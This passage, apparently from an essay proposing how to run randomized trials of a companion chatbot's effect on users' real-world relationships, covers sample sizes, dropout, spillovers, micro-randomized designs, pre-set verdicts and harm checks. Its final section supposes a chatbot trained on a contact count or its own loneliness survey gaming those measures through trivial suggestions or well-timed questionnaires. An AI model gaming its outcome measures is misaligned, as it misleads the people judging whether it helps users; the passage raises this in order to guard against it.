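I would plan for the last row, a total of 1,470 people to detect an effect of 0.2 SD or 5,880 to detect 0.1 SD. Even an effect of 0.2 SD may be hard to achieve. Giving up AI for two weeks changed in-person interactions by 0.18 SD and loneliness by 0.10 SD. A trial of 1,470 people would have about a 71% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 SD and a 29% chance of detecting one of 0.10 SD. These are measured effects, so if people misremember their contact, the true effects would have to be larger.

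Finding out who benefits takes many more participants than finding out whether the chatbot helps on average. If half the participants are lonely at the start, detecting a 0.2 SD difference between the chatbot's effects on lonely participants and on the rest takes about four times the sample needed to detect an average effect of 0.2 SD.

### People who stop using the chatbot

Many participants will stop using the chatbot before the year is over. In the three-week Replika trial, only 22% of the users who answered a later survey were still using the chatbot four weeks after the trial ended. The main analysis should still compare people by the group they were assigned to, even if they deleted the chatbot after two days. According to *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials*, this approach keeps the groups comparable and shows the effect of assigning a treatment, whether or not people stick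 to it.

*A causal model for longitudinal randomised trials with time-dependent non-compliance* warns that comparisons that leave out users who quit are prone to selection bias. Users who find the chatbot's suggestions annoying may quit, leaving mostly enthusiasts. Or users may stop opening the chatbot because they are busy with the friends it led them back to, and the analysis would then exclude its successes.

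Researchers can estimate the effect on people who use the chatbot only if they are given it, known as compliers. *Methods for estimating complier average causal effects for cost-effectiveness analysis* describes methods that rely on random assignment instead of comparing users with quitters. In the simplest case:

**effect on compliers = effect of assignment ÷ difference between the groups in the share who used the chatbot**

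Suppose assignment to the chatbot raises contact by 0.12 SD. If 70% of the assigned group and 10% of the control group use the chatbot regularly, the estimated effect on compliers (people who use it regularly only if assigned to it) is 0.12 ÷ 0.60, or 0.20 SD.

This calculation assumes that assignment affects only the people it turns into regular users. A user who opens the chatbot twice, takes its advice to call her sister and never returns would break that assumption. She isn't a regular user, but the calculation adds her extra calls to the estimated effect on people who are. The deactivation trial has the same problem. About 81% of the people who finished the two-week break had kept to it fully, so dividing by that share turns the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness into about 0.12 SD. But a participant who sent ChatGPT one message on day 13 would count as having broken the rules, even though she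 had spent almost the whole break without AI.

### People who leave the study

Researchers should keep surveying participants who stop using the chatbot. If those participants also stop answering, even the comparison by assigned group can be biased, as *Estimating causal effects of internet interventions in the context of nonadherence* points out.

Unequal dropout is an especially serious problem. Suppose 85% of the chatbot group and 75% of the group without it answer the three-month survey. A method developed by the economist David Lee estimates how far this difference could shift the result. Researchers remove the most sociable people from the chatbot group until the two response rates match, then recalculate the effect. Then they start again with the full group and remove the least sociable people instead. If contact follows a bell curve, the two results will be about 0.22 SD below and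 above the original estimate, so an apparent gain of 0.20 SD could reflect no real gain.

That is the worst case, and the truth is probably much closer to the original estimate. If the response rates differ by only two percentage points, the worst case shrinks to about 0.06 SD. Paying everyone the same amount for each survey, whether or not they use the chatbot, should help keep the gap in response rates small. In the deactivation trial, where the bonuses were very unequal, the gap was nearly 12 points.

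### When the friend is affected too

If two people in the trial call each other, the call counts for both of them, which can distort the measured effect. Suppose the chatbot leads each user to make one extra call a week, and 30% of those calls go to people in the group without a chatbot. That group gains 0.3 calls per person, so the measured effect is 0.7 calls instead of 1.

The error can also make the chatbot look better than it is. If users meet one friend more often by seeing another less, and the neglected friend is in the comparison group, that group's contact with friends falls.

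Friends will often be assigned different versions of the chatbot in a university trial, but rarely in a trial that recruits adult strangers from across a country. University researchers could randomly assign whole halls of residence, so that most friends get the same version. This needs more people, because students in the same hall tend to have similar social lives. With 50 students per hall, and 2% of the variation in contact due to differences between halls, the sample would have to be about twice as large.

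The chatbot can also affect users' friends and relatives outside the trial, though this doesn't bias the comparison. If a user starts calling her sister Mia for an hour every Sunday, Mia may gain an hour of company, or she may give up her usual call with their mother. To find out, researchers could ask some participants to nominate a friend or relative and survey that person about their own social life.

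### Randomizing each suggestion

Before starting a year-long main trial, a company could run a micro-randomized trial to find out which of the chatbot's suggestions get people to call someone. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) describes this design as a first experimental step in developing an app's prompts.

A micro-randomized trial randomizes the same person repeatedly, whereas an ordinary trial keeps each person in one group throughout. For example, every evening at six, the app could randomize whether the chatbot suggests that a user contact someone. Researchers would then check whether the user did so within the next two days, and compare evenings with and without a suggestion.

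*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using HeartSteps, an app that encouraged inactive adults to move. Five times a day for six weeks, the app had a 60% chance of suggesting a short walk or stretch, unless the person was driving or already walking. The chance was that high because people in pilot testing missed about one suggestion a day while their phones were in a bag or coat pocket.

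The trial had only 37 participants, but with 210 possible prompts each, it offered up to 7,770 chances to compare a prompt with no prompt. Suggestions raised the number of steps people took in the next half hour by about 14% (95% confidence interval −1% to 31%). The estimated effect fell from 66% on the first day to 16% halfway through. The effect of a chatbot's suggestions could fade in the same way, and a micro-randomized trial would show this within weeks.

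The trial wouldn't show whether anyone's ties had grown, for two reasons. One is that people may change when they contact someone without doing it more often. If a user always calls her sister on Sunday, a suggestion on Thursday may get her to call then and skip Sunday. The trial would record a success, although she called no more often that week. Qian and colleagues raise the same concern about exercise, since someone who walks after a prompt may walk less later.

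The other reason is that everyone gets prompts at some times and not at others. No group goes without them throughout, so researchers can't tell how people's friendships would have developed without prompts. Running the trial for longer doesn't help. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long successor to HeartSteps that still has a single group. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* covers a similar trial for heart patients and acknowledges that the trial has no control group for its long-term outcomes.

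Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, uses a newer method to estimate how adding one prompt to the usual schedule affects an outcome at the end of the trial. In HeartSteps, an extra suggestion during the first five weeks changed people's average daily steps in week six by an estimated 69, with an interval from −107 to 245. Qian argues that early suggestions had more lasting effects than late ones, but the interval for that trend also includes zero. For a chatbot, this method could suggest whether one more reminder in March affects a user's friendships in December, but it couldn't show how a year of using the chatbot affected those friendships.

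Researchers can combine the two designs. BariFit, a 120-day trial for weight-loss surgery patients, randomized some features once at the start and others every day. A chatbot trial could likewise assign people to the three groups and then vary the timing of suggestions within the encouraging group. But this would withhold some suggestions the product would normally make, so the year-long result might understate the product's effect. I would run the micro-randomized trial first, choose the best suggestions, and keep them fixed during the year-long trial.

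### Deciding in advance what counts

The published plan should also say what each result would mean. Otherwise, a company whose users feel less lonely but see nobody new may decide afterwards that loneliness was the point all along. These rules apply to the comparison between the encouraging chatbot and no chatbot:

| Verdict | Human ties | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting bridging | Contact is higher at 3 months, and the chosen 12-month measure of ties is higher too | Any result |
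| Bridging, not shown to last | Contact is higher at 3 months, but the 12-month measure shows no clear gain | Any result |
| Substitution | The intervals rule out a gain of 0.2 SD in contact, network size or quality | Lower |
| Displacement | Contact is lower | Any result |
| No meaningful effect | The intervals rule out a change of 0.2 SD in either direction | The same |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | Any result |

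"Higher" and "lower" mean that the whole 95% confidence interval is on one side of zero. The same chatbot can get two verdicts, since users may feel less lonely while losing contact. Researchers should choose a 12-month measure that matches the company's claim. If the company says its chatbot helps couples get on better, they should measure the quality of ties rather than the number of friends.

Suppose loneliness falls by 0.25 SD and contact rises by 0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.19. If the results for network size and quality are similar, this counts as substitution. If contact had instead risen by 0.12 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.26, the result would be inconclusive, and neither the company's claim of bridging nor its critics' claim of substitution would be supported.

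The threshold of 0.2 SD is a compromise, so a chatbot with a real benefit of 0.1 SD could be classified as substitution. Ruling out a gain that small would take the trial of 5,880 people. With 1,470 people, the interval would extend about 0.14 SD either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be consistent with a gain of 0.1 SD.

### Checking for harm

The daily surveys should ask how each contact felt and whether the user regretted it, because more contact is not always better for the user. A chatbot that tells a lonely user to call her ex could send her back to someone who hit her, but the call would count as a success in the trial's data. If the chatbot helped her leave him, her contact might fall for months, which would count as displacement.

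The other person can be at risk too. A user may have an ex who has blocked him or a daughter who has asked him to stop calling. The chatbot would treat both relationships as lapsed ties to revive.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers should test the chatbot on scripted conversations about violence, stalking and family estrangement. Users should be able to list people the chatbot must never suggest contacting. During the trial, researchers should ask every group the same private questions about threats, unwanted contact and painful rejections, and compare how often these happen in each group. The questions shouldn't appear in notifications, because a controlling partner may read the user's phone. An independent safety board should see the answers as they come in and be able to stop the chatbot from encouraging contact.

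If about 300 people in the encouraging group finish the trial and none reports serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 people in every million users. The company would therefore have to keep checking for harm after the trial.

### When the measure becomes the target

A company that learns its chatbot will be judged on how often users contact other people may start training it to raise that number. The measure then becomes less informative, because the easiest way to raise it is to suggest trivial contacts. Sending a thumbs-up to seven people counts as seven contacts, while an hour on the phone with a sister counts as one.

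Survey scores are just as vulnerable. If the chatbot gives the loneliness questionnaire itself, training could favour versions that give it after an especially warm conversation, or that first remind the user how many people care about her. Nobody at the company would have to intend this, because training favours whatever improves the score.

Facebook ran into a similar problem after announcing in January 2018 that its News Feed would prioritize posts that prompted "meaningful social interactions", particularly among friends and family. It needed things it could count, such as comments and reshares, but an argument between strangers can produce many comments without being what most people would call meaningful. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Publishers and political parties had found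 that divisive posts drew more comments, and were adjusting what they posted.

A chatbot company that wants to prevent gaming should find it easier than Facebook did, because it controls what its chatbot suggests. On Facebook, thousands of outside publishers were competing for the attention score.

The simplest protection is to keep the trial's outcomes out of training. An independent team should run the surveys outside the app and withhold the results from the company until the trial ends. The trial should also include measures that trivial messages can't easily improve, such as calls longer than five minutes, messages that get a reply, and reports from users' friends. The company can still train on short-term results from its own micro-randomized trials. If those results keep improving while the independent measures stay flat, the training is probably producing more messages but not closer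 ties.

The company should also leave the chatbot unchanged during the trial, apart from safety fixes. This would be difficult in an industry that releases new models every few months, and users may have moved to a newer version by the time the results are out. Because the results apply only to the version tested, a major update would need at least a new three-month test of its effect on contact.
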